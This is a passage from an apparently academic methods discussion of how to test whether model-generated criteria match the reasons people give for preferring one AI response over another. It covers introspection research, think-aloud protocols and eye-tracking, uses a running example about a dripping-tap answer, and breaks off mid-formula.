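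Early work of this kind, known as policy capturing, mostly studied clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. In a 1971 review, Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that every study allowing the comparison had found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson, discussing the review, were more struck that almost all the studies had found some agreement. They attributed this agreement to training, since a clinician can recall the textbook rule for a diagnosis without observing how they made a particular judgment.

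Some of the discrepancies may come from the researchers' methods. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two reconstructions of how a person judges, one inferred from the judgments and one from the person's description, and either can be wrong. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) found that predictions from people's stated weights closely matched a regression's when the policies people described were essentially linear, meaning that each attribute contributed separately to the total. A regression that only adds up attributes can't represent a rule such as caring about layout only when an answer is long, so an accurate report of that rule may look mistaken.

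Older studies assumed that everyone weighs and adds up the attributes of each option. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding by one attribute alone, and found that only 40% of their participants fit the older assumption. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described in a table of nine attributes. The average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they only had to name it to report their weights accurately, but leaving them out lowered the two averages for homes only to 0.75 and 0.82. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result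 for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing other people each participant's choices and paying them for accurate guesses about the weights. The outsiders' accuracy averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' 0.80 and 0.57. So the participants knew something about their own judgments that outsiders couldn't infer from common sense and the record of choices. That knowledge may have come from direct awareness or just from familiarity with their own habits, but either would be enough for checking a model's criteria.

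The accuracy of people's reports ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about how introspective people considered themselves didn't predict it, so researchers can't use them to identify reliable reporters.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had less encouraging results. In their first study, 191 people made 14 choices among hypothetical schools with seven attributes, then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.52, and across four studies the average ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. To see how much of the shortfall was measurement error, the researchers simulated people who followed the stated weights exactly. The average correlation for these simulated people was 0.79, which is therefore a fairer target than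 1. Depending on the study, stated and fitted weights implied different choices in 16% to 21% of decisions.

It is tempting to set 0.80 against 0.52 and conclude that people know their taste in homes better than their taste in schools. But the two teams calculated different things. Morris and colleagues took one person at a time and correlated the weights across attributes. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and correlated the weights across people. Three invented readers show how far apart the two can be:

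| Reader | Fitted weights (accuracy, directness, layout) | Stated weights (accuracy, directness, layout) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 30, 10 | 50, 35, 15 |
| 2 | 55, 35, 10 | 55, 30, 15 |
| 3 | 50, 30, 20 | 60, 30, 10 |

All three readers know that accuracy matters most to them and layout least, so the correlation between stated and actual weights is above 0.97 for each reader. But the reader who gives accuracy the most weight claims to give it the least of the three, and across readers the correlation for accuracy is −1. The correlation within each reader is relevant if a list of criteria is meant to describe what readers generally care about, while the correlation across readers is relevant if the list is meant to describe how Maria differs from other readers.

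### When people are likely to be right

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report their reasons accurately when the real influence is easy to notice and sounds like a good reason, and when there are few other plausible reasons. They expect people to miss the effects of position, order and context, and of things that didn't happen, such as a friend's failure to say hello. They also expect accuracy to fall over time, since people forget what was in front of them and fill the gaps with conventional explanations.

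Morris and colleagues' participants had a fairly easy task. The attributes were labelled, the same nine appeared every time, and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. Someone comparing two chatbot answers has to find the attributes in the prose, and almost any pair offers many plausible reasons for preferring either answer. Length and layout seem especially easy to overlook, because few people regard them as reasons to believe an answer. The correlations for AI responses are therefore probably lower than those for homes, though not necessarily zero.

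Annotators who have studied written guidelines could do better, for the same reason as the clinicians. But they could also judge by something else and then recite the guidelines, so their accuracy needs checking too.

PRISM makes it possible to check some of this on AI responses by comparing participants' stated priorities with their ratings. A researcher could score each response on the seven qualities participants were asked about, estimate how strongly each quality goes with a person's ratings, and correlate those estimates with that person's stated priorities. But PRISM has only about 21 ratings per person, too few to estimate seven separate weights well. Comparing groups would be more practical. If stated priorities are accurate, factuality should raise ratings more among people who called it very important than among people who didn't. Simulating participants who follow their stated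 priorities exactly, as in Cash and Oppenheimer's study, would show how large a difference to expect.

The comparison tests whether these people know what they value in general. They stated their priorities before seeing the responses, so even a good result would not show that they can explain a particular choice. The comparison also covers only the qualities on the list, which does not include length.

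### Asking people to approve the model's criteria

A common shortcut is to show people the model's criteria and ask whether the criteria explain their choice, which avoids having to match free-text comments to criteria. Unlike someone rating an explanation of a model's decision, these people have some knowledge of the judgment being explained, so their approval is some evidence. But reading the criteria can change what they think.

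Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how far model-written arguments change people's judgments on questions of common sense. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of 200 possible answers, and people rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). For questions about social situations, wrong answers averaged 2.81 with the argument in favour and 1.85 with the argument against, while correct answers averaged 3.84 and 2.72. The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation. If a model's argument can shift people's ratings by about a point even on familiar matters, it can presumably also persuade them that they chose an answer for its clarity, although Palta and colleagues didn't test that.

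Giving reasons can change a preference even when no model is involved. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Writing down reasons had apparently changed their preferences by focusing them on whatever was easy to put into words. Choice blindness can also have lasting effects. Wu cites later experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their next choices.

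Asking people for reasons after every pair may alter their choices, while asking only at the end makes them rely on older memories. A reasonable compromise is to ask after a random subset of pairs and have a second group choose without explaining anything. If the two groups choose differently, the questions are affecting the choices.

### Experts with a rubric and experts without one

Having people apply the criteria might seem safer than asking whether they approve of them. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with direct choice, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality. For some tasks the lawyers scored the answers on a rubric written by other legal experts, and for other tasks they chose the better of two answers.

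When the lawyers chose directly between two answers, they favoured the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and scoring took more than twice as long as choosing. The two answers got the same score in about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria. The lawyers evidently responded to differences that the rubrics didn't capture.

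Those differences may not have been subtle. Better answers tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 more pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that about 66% of the direct choices' advantage over guessing was associated with length. That would leave about 6 of the 17 percentage points, not much more than the rubrics' 4, though length may have helped the rubric scores too. Extra length can also be part of quality in legal work, where an answer has to deal with exceptions.

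JudgmentBench suggests that scoring by criteria and choosing directly are different activities. If Maria scored both answers about the tap on the model's four criteria and A scored higher, that wouldn't show that she had used those criteria when she chose. JudgmentBench doesn't show whether a lawyer's rubric scores would contradict the same lawyer's choices, because nobody did both on the same task. The rubrics also weren't written to describe how these lawyers judge.

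### Making approval informative

Approval is worth more if people have a real opportunity to withhold it. A study could work like this:

1. People choose between the responses and write their reasons before they see any criteria.
2. They then see criteria from several sources in random order, with nothing to indicate where each came from, and say whether each one made them choose as they did. "None of these" is an acceptable answer.
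3. Some of the criteria are false. For the dripping tap, one might be "A warns against overtightening the handle", which neither response does.
4. Some come from a model that was told the other response had won.
5. Some pairs come back later, with left and right exchanged.

Showing people false criteria reveals who agrees with anything, but such criteria are easy to reject. An old experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, suggests a harder test. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The difficult solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and most of them had the answer within a minute. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which other trials had shown did not help. All of these people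 said that the useless hint had helped them and that the real one had not. The most demanding test would use false criteria of this kind, which describe real differences between the responses that sound relevant but don't affect people's judgments. Finding them takes an experiment that varies the responses.

Maria could truthfully say that she liked B's friendly tone and still have chosen A. When she is shown criteria for the opposite choice, she should therefore be asked whether a quality made her choose A, not whether she valued it. A criterion that appears for both choices, such as "clear", should be left out of the score, because people would probably approve it whichever they picked.

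Suppose readers approve 78% of the model's criteria, 55% of the plausible but ineffective ones and 12% of the plainly false ones (invented figures). They rejected most of the false criteria, so they were reading with some care. But the 78% alone would overstate the support for the model's list, because it is only 23 points higher than the approval rate for criteria that had nothing to do with anyone's choice.

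Repeated pairs show how much there is to explain. Suppose people make the same choice 80% of the time on the second showing. Let $p$ be the chance that a person picks the response they usually favour. If $p$ is the same for every pair and the two choices are independent, then

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.80\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.89$$

so the best possible prediction would be right about 89% of the time. If people are instead certain about some pairs and toss a coin on the rest, the limit is 80%. A list of criteria that predicts 75% of choices would be close to the limit in either case. People who remember their first answer will seem more stable than they are, so the repeats should come well after the originals.

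Unstable judgments can also distort a whole dataset. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The consistent annotators may simply have held different views from the rest, so it is better to report results for both groups than to delete one and treat the other's ratings as the true preference. Consistent annotators can also be wrong about their reasons. Maria would probably choose A again next week and again explain that it got straight to the point, whether or not that was her real reason.

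## Recording people's thoughts while they judge

People who explain a choice afterwards may have forgotten what they thought about, or may give a reason that merely sounds right. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they decide. Researchers call this record a concurrent protocol. In a retrospective protocol, people finish deciding and then report what they remember thinking. Both can show which qualities came to mind, but neither directly shows which ones affected the choice.

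### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out the theory behind the method in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They assume that people can report only what they have attended to. This information stays briefly in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items, and only some of it reaches long-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate product 315 because they have to hold on to it, whereas someone adding 3 and 4 recalls the answer and has no steps to report.

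Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of speech. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they first put a wordless thought, such as an image, into words, which takes time but adds nothing new. Level 3 requires extra thinking, such as picking out thoughts of one kind or working out reasons. For example, a driver who has to call out every hazard must keep checking whether what they see counts as one.

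Thinking aloud stays within the first two levels, so the theory predicts that it will slow people down slightly without changing what they think about. Asking people for reasons moves them to Level 3. If Maria had to explain each reaction to the two answers about the tap, she might go back to A to look for a reason and read the opening sentence she had skipped. She would then be judging differently from when she is left alone.

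Ericsson and Simon also use the theory to reply to Nisbett and Wilson. They argue that people give inaccurate reports when asked about something they never attended to, because they have to guess. This is a reasonable defence of thinking aloud, but it concedes a significant limitation, because if the stocking shoppers never thought about position, a recording of their thoughts would have missed it too.

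A remark is weaker evidence of what someone was thinking if the researcher's question suggested it. In Ericsson and Simon's example, the best evidence that someone used a subgoal is an unprompted description of it. An answer to "Did you use any subgoals?" is weaker, and a yes to a question about one particular subgoal is weaker still. Similarly, if Maria says unprompted that B never mentions shutting off the water, that is better evidence that she thought about accuracy than if she only agrees, when asked, that accuracy mattered.

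Retrospective protocols work best when the task is short and people report their thoughts immediately afterward, while some are still in short-term memory. Asking people at the end of a long session how they made their choices is much riskier, since they may describe how people should choose rather than how they did. After each pair, a researcher could say "Tell me everything you remember thinking since the two answers appeared" rather than "Why did you choose A?", which asks for a reason.

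### Whether speaking changes the judgment

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the theory in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. The effect of thinking aloud on performance was indistinguishable from zero ($r=-0.03$), but having to describe or explain their thoughts improved people's performance. Speaking of any kind tended to slow people down. The test wasn't independent, because Ericsson also helped to write the theory, but the difference between thinking aloud and explaining is what the theory predicted.

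The result is less reassuring for preferences, because performance here means success that can be measured objectively, and a preference has no right answer. Speaking could lead people to favour whichever response is easier to talk about, and a measure of accuracy would not detect that.

Exam marking is a closer comparison. In *Using 'thinking aloud' to investigate judgements about A-level standards*, Greatorex and Nádas (2009) had five senior examiners judge science scripts, sometimes in pairs, first silently at home and later while thinking aloud. In their interim results, they found that thinking aloud made little difference to the examiners' decisions. This is only modest support because the study had five participants, used different samples of scripts in the two conditions and always put the silent condition first.

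Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to combine four numbers to make 24, and 60 others play without being asked to speak. On the same problems, the speakers solved 49% and the control group 53%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance ($p=0.067$). The speakers took 125 seconds on average and the control group 118.

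Wurgaft and colleagues also checked whether speaking changed which problems people found hard. Across problems, the success rates of two random groups of speakers correlated at 0.83, and those of speakers and the control group at 0.79, which was not significantly different. A study of preferences could make the same check using the share of people who chose response A in each pair. If silent readers agree with speakers about as well as they agree with one another, speaking probably hasn't changed much. Researchers should also compare how often each group picks the longer response, because a small shift across all pairs might barely affect the correlation.

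### A procedure for preference pairs

A study could proceed as follows:

1. Participants practise on something unrelated. Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, had examiners count the windows in their house aloud. A practice pair with feedback would teach people what to look for.
2. The researcher gives a neutral instruction. Chambers and Cunningham's included "Please say anything that comes into your head while doing the task." It should not mention reasons or criteria.
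3. Participants judge the pairs while software records their voices and screens. If someone falls silent, the researcher says only "please keep talking", as Greatorex and Nádas did. A question about the layout would make people think about layout.
4. A randomly chosen control group judges the same pairs in silence.
5. Researchers transcribe the recordings with times and split them into segments, each containing one thought. They should keep the hesitations, which may help to show when someone was undecided.
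6. People who have not seen the model's criteria develop a coding scheme from some of the transcripts. Two coders then apply it separately to the rest.
7. Someone else matches the codes to the model's list, using rules set in advance.

The coding scheme should record which response each remark favours and separate reading aloud from judging. It also needs a code for concerns that people raise and then dismiss.

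Coders can agree most of the time just because most segments have nothing to do with a given code, so their agreement needs the same correction for chance as the matching model's agreement in *RubricBench*. For two coders, the corrected figure is Cohen's kappa. Suppose each coder applies the code "formatting" to 5% of segments, and they agree on 92% of all segments. Chance alone would produce agreement on $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$, so kappa is only $(0.92-0.905)/(1-0.905)$, or about 0.16. Only 1% of all segments would have received the code from both coders. Researchers should therefore report kappa for each code as well as for the whole scheme.

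### Maria thinks aloud

If Maria had thought aloud about the tap, her protocol might have looked like this:

| What Maria says | Code |
|---|---|
| "Shut off the water under the sink, take the handle off" | Reading A aloud |
| "Yeah, I could do that" | Leans toward A, no criterion |
| "This one never mentions the water" | Missing step, counts against B |
| "I'd have turned it off anyway" | Dismisses the missing step |
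| "OK, A" | Choice |

The protocol corrects one mistake in her written reason. She later gives directness as her reason but never mentions it while choosing. But a researcher who only counted mentions would credit her choice to accuracy, which she considered and dismissed. Formatting decided her choice, but it is missing from the protocol because she never thought about it.

With more readers, the researcher can compare the concerns people voice with the model's criteria of accuracy, directness, tone and formatting. The figures below are invented and assume 40 readers.

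| Concern | On the model's list? | Readers who voiced it | Voiced it before leaning | Usual place in order of mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing water step | Yes, as accuracy | 22 | 9 | Third |
| Whether the writer knows plumbing | No | 17 | 12 | Second |
| Friendly or fake tone | Yes | 14 | 10 | First |
| Numbered steps | Yes | 11 | 8 | First |
| Getting to the point | Yes, as directness | 4 | 1 | Third |

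The model's list omits a concern that 17 readers voiced and includes directness, which only four mentioned, three of them after they had started to favour a response. If many of the 40 readers then wrote that A got straight to the point, directness would look like a rationalization, though some might be using the phrase to sum up several smaller reactions. Researchers should ask for written reasons only on the last pair, and vary which pair that is, because people who expect the question may start preparing an answer.

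The order in which readers mention things needs careful interpretation. B expresses sympathy in its first line, so readers are likely to comment on tone early whether or not it matters to them. The coder also has to infer when a reader began to favour one response, usually from the first remark that supports it, but Maria had made up her mind before she said anything.

A concern that comes up late in a judgement can still change the decision. Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut (2025), in *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*, recorded a teacher who liked one pupil's text because it was funny but picked the other after considering how well each held together. The teacher had been told to judge only coherence and cohesion, so those criteria may have influenced the choice more than they would have without that instruction. In Lumley's *Assessing second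 language writing*, four experienced raters who also thought aloud struggled to reconcile their first impressions with the wording of the rating scale.

### Mentioning a quality without being swayed by it

No published study appears to have compared think-aloud protocols with a model's list of criteria for preference pairs. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) had people think aloud while using web search and an AI chat system to answer health questions, but they weren't choosing between responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) studied choices between AI responses, but it recorded how people read instead of what they said.

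Chambers and Cunningham's study of exam marking comes closer to the question because it combined thinking aloud with an experiment. Ten examiners ranked physical education scripts in sets of four, thinking aloud for about 30 minutes of the work. They didn't know that the researchers had edited some of the scripts, changing one feature that was not supposed to affect the mark. Each examiner saw either the original or the edited version of a script.

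The table shows how many examiners mentioned each feature and how much the edit changed the scripts' perceived quality, converted into marks out of 60. The 95% ranges follow from the standard errors that Chambers and Cunningham report.

| Edit | Examiners who mentioned the feature | Average effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers replaced by blanks | 7 of 10 | −5.2 marks | −9.6 to −0.8 |
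| Handwriting made easier to read | 6 of 10 | +4.7 marks | −0.1 to +9.4 |
| Crossings-out and insertions tidied | 5 of 10 | +1.0 mark | −6.4 to +8.3 |
| Spelling, punctuation and grammar improved | 4 of 10 | +1.3 marks | −2.3 to +4.8 |

More examiners mentioned the two features with large estimated effects, which is some evidence that what examiners say reflects what affects their judgements. But half of them mentioned untidiness and four mentioned spelling, punctuation or grammar, and neither had a detectable effect. Chambers and Cunningham find the lack of a detectable effect encouraging for the exam. With only ten scripts per feature, though, the range for untidiness includes effects larger than the one they found for blanks, so it may still have mattered.

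Counting how often people mention a quality can mislead, because they may mention it when they are trying not to be influenced by it. One examiner called an answer correct "even though spelt wrong", mentioning spelling only to dismiss it. Another wrote in a questionnaire that they had tried to ignore handwriting. A transcript can't show whether such attempts succeeded.

The coding was also not independent enough for a test of model-generated criteria. One researcher coded all the recordings, looking for the four features the study had already chosen and for any others that should not have affected the mark.

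### Quick judgments and long texts

Some people say almost nothing useful while thinking aloud. Sickinger and colleagues had eight teachers think aloud while choosing between English texts by Austrian pupils. Six mostly read one text and then the other before comparing them. The other two scanned both texts for a few key features. When judging short texts as a whole, these two completed 28 and 24 pairs, while the others each completed between 6 and 12 in the same time. For one pair, one of the two said only "The next two: clearly the right one."

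The two quick judges had been among the most reliable in an earlier phase of the project, so they were not careless. One explanation, from Ericsson and Simon's theory, is that with practice people stop attending to the intermediate steps of a task and so cannot report them. The same may be true of an annotator who has compared thousands of chatbot answers. If that annotator never mentions formatting, this is very weak evidence that formatting had no effect.

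The quick judges took longer and read more of the text aloud when a pair was close. Including more close pairs would therefore produce fuller protocols, but people may use different criteria for close pairs than for easy ones, so researchers should report the two kinds separately.

The teachers varied so much in how they thought aloud that Sickinger and colleagues dropped their plan to code and count the remarks, and described patterns instead. They also gave the teachers a sheet of official criteria to use while judging. That suits an exam, but it makes the teachers' remarks about those criteria less informative. In a test of model-generated criteria, participants should not see the list until they have finished judging.

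Reading also interferes with thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon expect people to leave some thoughts unspoken when the task takes priority, and a long chatbot answer takes a lot of reading. Some of the teachers read silently, while others read passages aloud and showed what they were considering only through the words they stressed. Inferring criteria from such reading is risky, because Maria could read B's sympathetic first line aloud without noticing its tone.

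Researchers can reduce the problem by having half the participants think aloud while the other half read silently and then report what they remember straight after each pair. The second group will forget some thoughts, but speaking can't interfere with their reading. Concerns that appear in both groups are less likely to result from how they were collected.

### Using a model to code the speech

Transcribing and coding used to limit most think-aloud studies to a few people. Wurgaft and colleagues automated both, using a speech-to-text model to transcribe their recordings and a language model to turn each transcript into a graph of the arithmetic steps the person had tried. Two of the researchers also coded 50 trials by hand, which took them 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that pace, coding all 4,947 trials would have taken 816 hours, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in under two hours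 for $74.

All seven language models tested agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although the best models came fairly close. The choice of model also affected the findings. With Claude's coding, people who worked backwards from one subgoal solved 65% of problems, compared with 53% for those who set no subgoal. With two other models, such patterns were weaker or not statistically significant. Those models made more errors, which is a good reason to trust Claude's coding over theirs. But software can't check what someone meant by "this one feels more solid" in the way it can detect an impossible step in arithmetic.

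Of the 6,400 trials, 1,240 contained nothing relevant to the task, even though a voice detector reminded quiet participants to speak. Discarding such recordings could bias a study of preferences if the people who say least also judge fastest, because the remaining transcripts would overrepresent people who deliberate. Researchers should check whether the choices in the discarded trials differ from those in the other trials. They also need to check the transcripts against the audio, since the speech-to-text model sometimes turned silence into phrases such as "Thank you."

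Wurgaft and colleagues gave the coding model each participant's submitted answer, which makes sense when reconstructing arithmetic. In a study of preferences, telling the model which response the person chose would be a mistake, because the model might then read a vague remark as a reason for that choice, much as models do when they have to explain why a response won. Cutting the final choice from the transcript before coding is safer.

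Giving the coding model the criteria under test is also risky. Maria named no quality when she said "Yeah, I could do that," but a model given a list of four criteria might file her remark under directness or formatting. The model should first describe each concern without a list, quoting the words that support its description. A different model or a person can then match those descriptions to the criteria, and human coders should check a sample.

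Researchers could help show how much the list of criteria biases the coding model by having it code the same transcripts twice, once with criteria generated from the real choices and once with criteria generated after swapping the winners and losers. Suppose readers mostly chose A, and the model finds about as much support for "prefers a friendly explanation" as for "prefers numbered steps". Human coders should then check whether the readers voiced both preferences or the model reported support for a criterion just because it was on the list.

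## Recording where people look

Maria said nothing about layout while she thought aloud, and a fast annotator may say almost nothing. Eye-tracking doesn't depend on people speaking. A camera follows their eyes as they read, so a researcher can check whether they looked at the words a criterion is about. The recording won't show whether those words affected their choice.

### From eye movements to words

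As people read, their eyes stop on one spot, typically for about a quarter of a second, then jump to the next, taking in almost nothing during the jump. Each stop is called a fixation. An area of interest is a region of the text, which can be as small as a word or as large as a whole response. Dwell time is the total length of the fixations in an area, and a revisit is a return to that area after looking somewhere else.

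Matching fixations to words is error-prone because recorded gaze tends to drift up or down the screen. Someone reading the third line can appear to be on the fourth. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) drew a region around every word and assigned each fixation to the nearest one. If a fixation seemed to land on a different line but further to the right, the software moved it back to the line the person had been reading. This is usually correct, because readers of English start a new line on the left, but it could also erase a real jump down the page, such as when someone skims a numbered list.

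Even a good laboratory eye tracker is imprecise at the scale of text. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) used one with an average error of 0.76 degrees in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*. At their viewing distance of 60 cm, that is 8 mm, more than the usual distance between two lines of text on a screen. An error of this size hardly matters for large pictures, but for text, researchers need wide line spacing and regions of interest several words long.

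### Marking the evidence first

Researchers testing a list of criteria have to decide which words carry the evidence for each criterion before they record where people look. If they wait, almost any gaze pattern will seem to support some criterion. A long look at B's opening line, for example, could be taken as a sign that the reader was attending to tone, directness or even accuracy.

A study could work like this:

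1. Two people who don't know which response readers chose mark the words in each response that bear on each criterion. Where the evidence is something missing, they record that there is nothing to mark.
2. The researchers compare the two sets of marks and set aside any criterion whose evidence the markers can't agree on.
3. They choose control regions of similar length and position that have nothing to do with the criteria.
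4. Readers then compare the responses side by side while the tracker runs, without seeing the criteria.
5. The researchers work out how many readers looked at each marked region, and whether it drew more gaze than its controls.

For the dripping tap, the marks might look like this:

| Criterion | What to mark | What gaze could show |
|---|---|---|
| "Names the repair in the first sentence" | "Replace the washer" in A; the opening sympathy in B | Whether the reader saw each opening |
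| "Tells the reader to shut off the water first" | The first step in A; nothing in B | Whether the reader saw the step in A, but not whether they missed it in B |
| "Gives the steps as a numbered list" | The numerals in A, though the shape of the list is visible from elsewhere on the page | Very little |
| "Uses a friendly tone" | B's opening sympathy, and wording scattered through the rest | Whether the reader saw the clearest example |
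| "Explains the repair coherently" | Everything | Whether the reader read enough to judge |

A factual error is the easiest case to mark. Suppose B told readers to turn a screw clockwise to loosen it. The mistake is the word "clockwise", and someone who never looked at that phrase can't have rejected B because of it. A heading is also easy to mark because it has its own line, and the white space around it leaves room for the tracker's errors. People can notice a heading without looking straight at it, but they can't read its words while looking at a distant part of the page.

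Tone is much harder to mark. B's sympathy is mostly in its first line, but its friendliness also comes from words throughout the response, and two markers would probably disagree about which ones. Coherence depends on how sentences fit together, so its region is the whole response. If the marked region is the whole text, then people looking at it shows only that they read the response.

Nobody appears to have tested model-generated criteria this way. The closest study is *Tracing How Annotators Think*, which recorded how 300 people read pairs of AI responses. It also asked them to pick a reason for each choice from a short menu, such as "More Accurate" or "More Concise", but didn't connect those reasons to the words people had read. The data are public, so someone could make that connection by marking the evidence in the 1,000 pairs, as long as the markers did so before seeing the reading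 records.

### How people read the responses they reject

In the OASST-ETC study, 24 people read responses to 360 prompts from a public dataset, OASST1. Each person judged responses to about 30 prompts. For each one, they read the prompt, read and rated the two responses in turn, then chose between them. They did not fixate on about half of the words, which is normal because readers skip many short or predictable words. A criterion that depends on a single word such as "not" is risky to test with eye tracking, because readers may take the word in without stopping on it.

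People made slightly more fixations per word on rejected responses and spent slightly longer reading each word, with a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. If the differences followed a bell curve, the rejected response would have the longer reading time in nearly three out of five pairs.

But Lopez-Cardona and colleagues called a response "rejected" based on labels volunteers gave when OASST1 was built, and their own participants agreed with those labels only 58% of the time. This makes it hard to attribute the result to readers' preferences. If reading time depended on a reader's own choice, labels that matched that choice 58% of the time would shrink the measured difference to $0.58-0.42=0.16$ of its real size. The real difference would have to be about six times the one they measured, which seems implausibly large.

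The difference more likely came mostly from the texts. The preferred responses were longer, and people may skim long answers more. The researchers also ran the responses through a model that predicts reading times from wording alone, with no information about which response readers preferred. It also predicted longer reading times for the rejected responses, though the difference was smaller.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* used people's own choices and replaced the eye tracker with a blurred page that readers uncovered by moving the mouse. Readers skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly near the end. They went back to the chosen response in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. These results fit a rule that more attention means liking, but those of the eye-tracking study do not, because people there spent more time per word on responses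 labelled as rejected.

Language models often end an answer with a summary or an offer of further help. A model comparing two responses may well list "ends with a useful summary" among the reasons one won, even though many readers will have made up their minds without reading that far.

Readers also differed a great deal in which words they focused on. When two readers chose the same response, only 16% of the words that either focused on were words that both focused on. When they chose different responses, the overlap was 13%, and the difference was not clearly significant. Two readers can evidently reach the same verdict from largely different parts of the text, so an average over all readers may describe a pattern that no individual followed.

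### Gaze moves towards the choice

Showing both options at once lets researchers record how people look back and forth between them. Papadopoulos and colleagues had 30 people each make 60 choices between two AI-generated images, with the prompt for the images on the same screen. The 1,800 trials drew on 150 image pairs, and each choice took 11 seconds on average. People divided their gaze about equally between the images until roughly a second before they pressed the key, then shifted towards the one they were about to choose, a pattern psychologists call the gaze cascade. By the time they responded, they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time.

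The last place people looked predicted their choice with 76% accuracy, but the first place did not predict it. When the researchers left out the last fixation and used measures such as dwell time and revisits, accuracy was 68%, with a 95% range of 61% to 74%. They take this as a sign that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Over the whole trial, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. During the last second, the chosen image's share rose from 50% to 80%, averaging about 65%. If people looked at the images for that whole second, they would look at the chosen one for 0.30 seconds longer, which is more than the difference for the entire trial. Papadopoulos and colleagues dropped the location of the last fixation but don't report removing the rest of the final second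 from their other measures. The cascade may therefore still account for much of the 68%.

The same problem could distort a test of criteria. If Maria chooses A and then rereads it before clicking, every criterion with evidence in A gains dwell time, whether or not it mattered to her. *Tracing How Annotators Think* suggests that this is common, since 74% of the people who reread anything went back to their chosen response last. Researchers should repeat their analysis without the last second or two of gaze data. This may not be enough for long texts, because readers can make up their minds well before they respond.

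Papadopoulos and colleagues analysed gaze across three regions, which were the left image, the right image and the prompt. They did not examine which parts of an image people looked at, or what was in those parts. Someone who rejected a picture for a malformed hand would appear the same in their data as someone who rejected it for its colours.

Switching between the options was more useful as a sign of doubt. People moved between the images 0.38 times a second when they had little confidence in their choice and 0.31 times when they had a lot. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, annotators who disagreed with each other also switched between responses more often. Researchers could use switching to find the pairs where people were unsure and a list of criteria has a less stable preference to explain.

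### Looking is not weighing

A long look can mean that a sentence matters to the reader or that it is badly written. *Tracing How Annotators Think* gives an example in which the prompt asks for flavourings for beef patties and the chosen response says mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". The reader lingered on that phrase, which is strange in a recipe and presumably didn't help the response get chosen.

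Readers can also take in important information very quickly. A reader who wants to know whether an answer mentions shutting off the water may need only a single fixation on A's first step. The same reader might spend several seconds on a confusing sentence about the valve without it affecting their choice.

People look at some things for reasons unrelated to their decision. Orquin and Mueller Loose's 2013 review, *Attention and Choice*, describes how an item's size, position and visual prominence attract attention, as does its relevance to the task. In Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, people comparing two AI responses side by side looked most at the early part of each. They concentrated on the opening words of the response on the right, but looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few in the response on the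 left. Raw dwell time would therefore make any criterion about openings look important, and more so for responses in some positions than in others.

Control regions help separate the attention a sentence draws because of its position from the attention it draws because of its content. Suppose a marked sentence contains 10% of a response's words and receives 15% of the dwell time, which is 1.5 times its share. If sentences in the same position in unrelated pairs receive 1.4 times their share, the marked sentence has drawn hardly any extra attention.

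Looking can also influence a choice. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual Fixations and the Computation and Comparison of Value in Simple Choice*, model people as comparing two options gradually and giving less credit to whichever one they aren't looking at. While someone looks at the left option, the balance moves towards it at an average rate of

$$d\,(v_L-\theta v_R)$$

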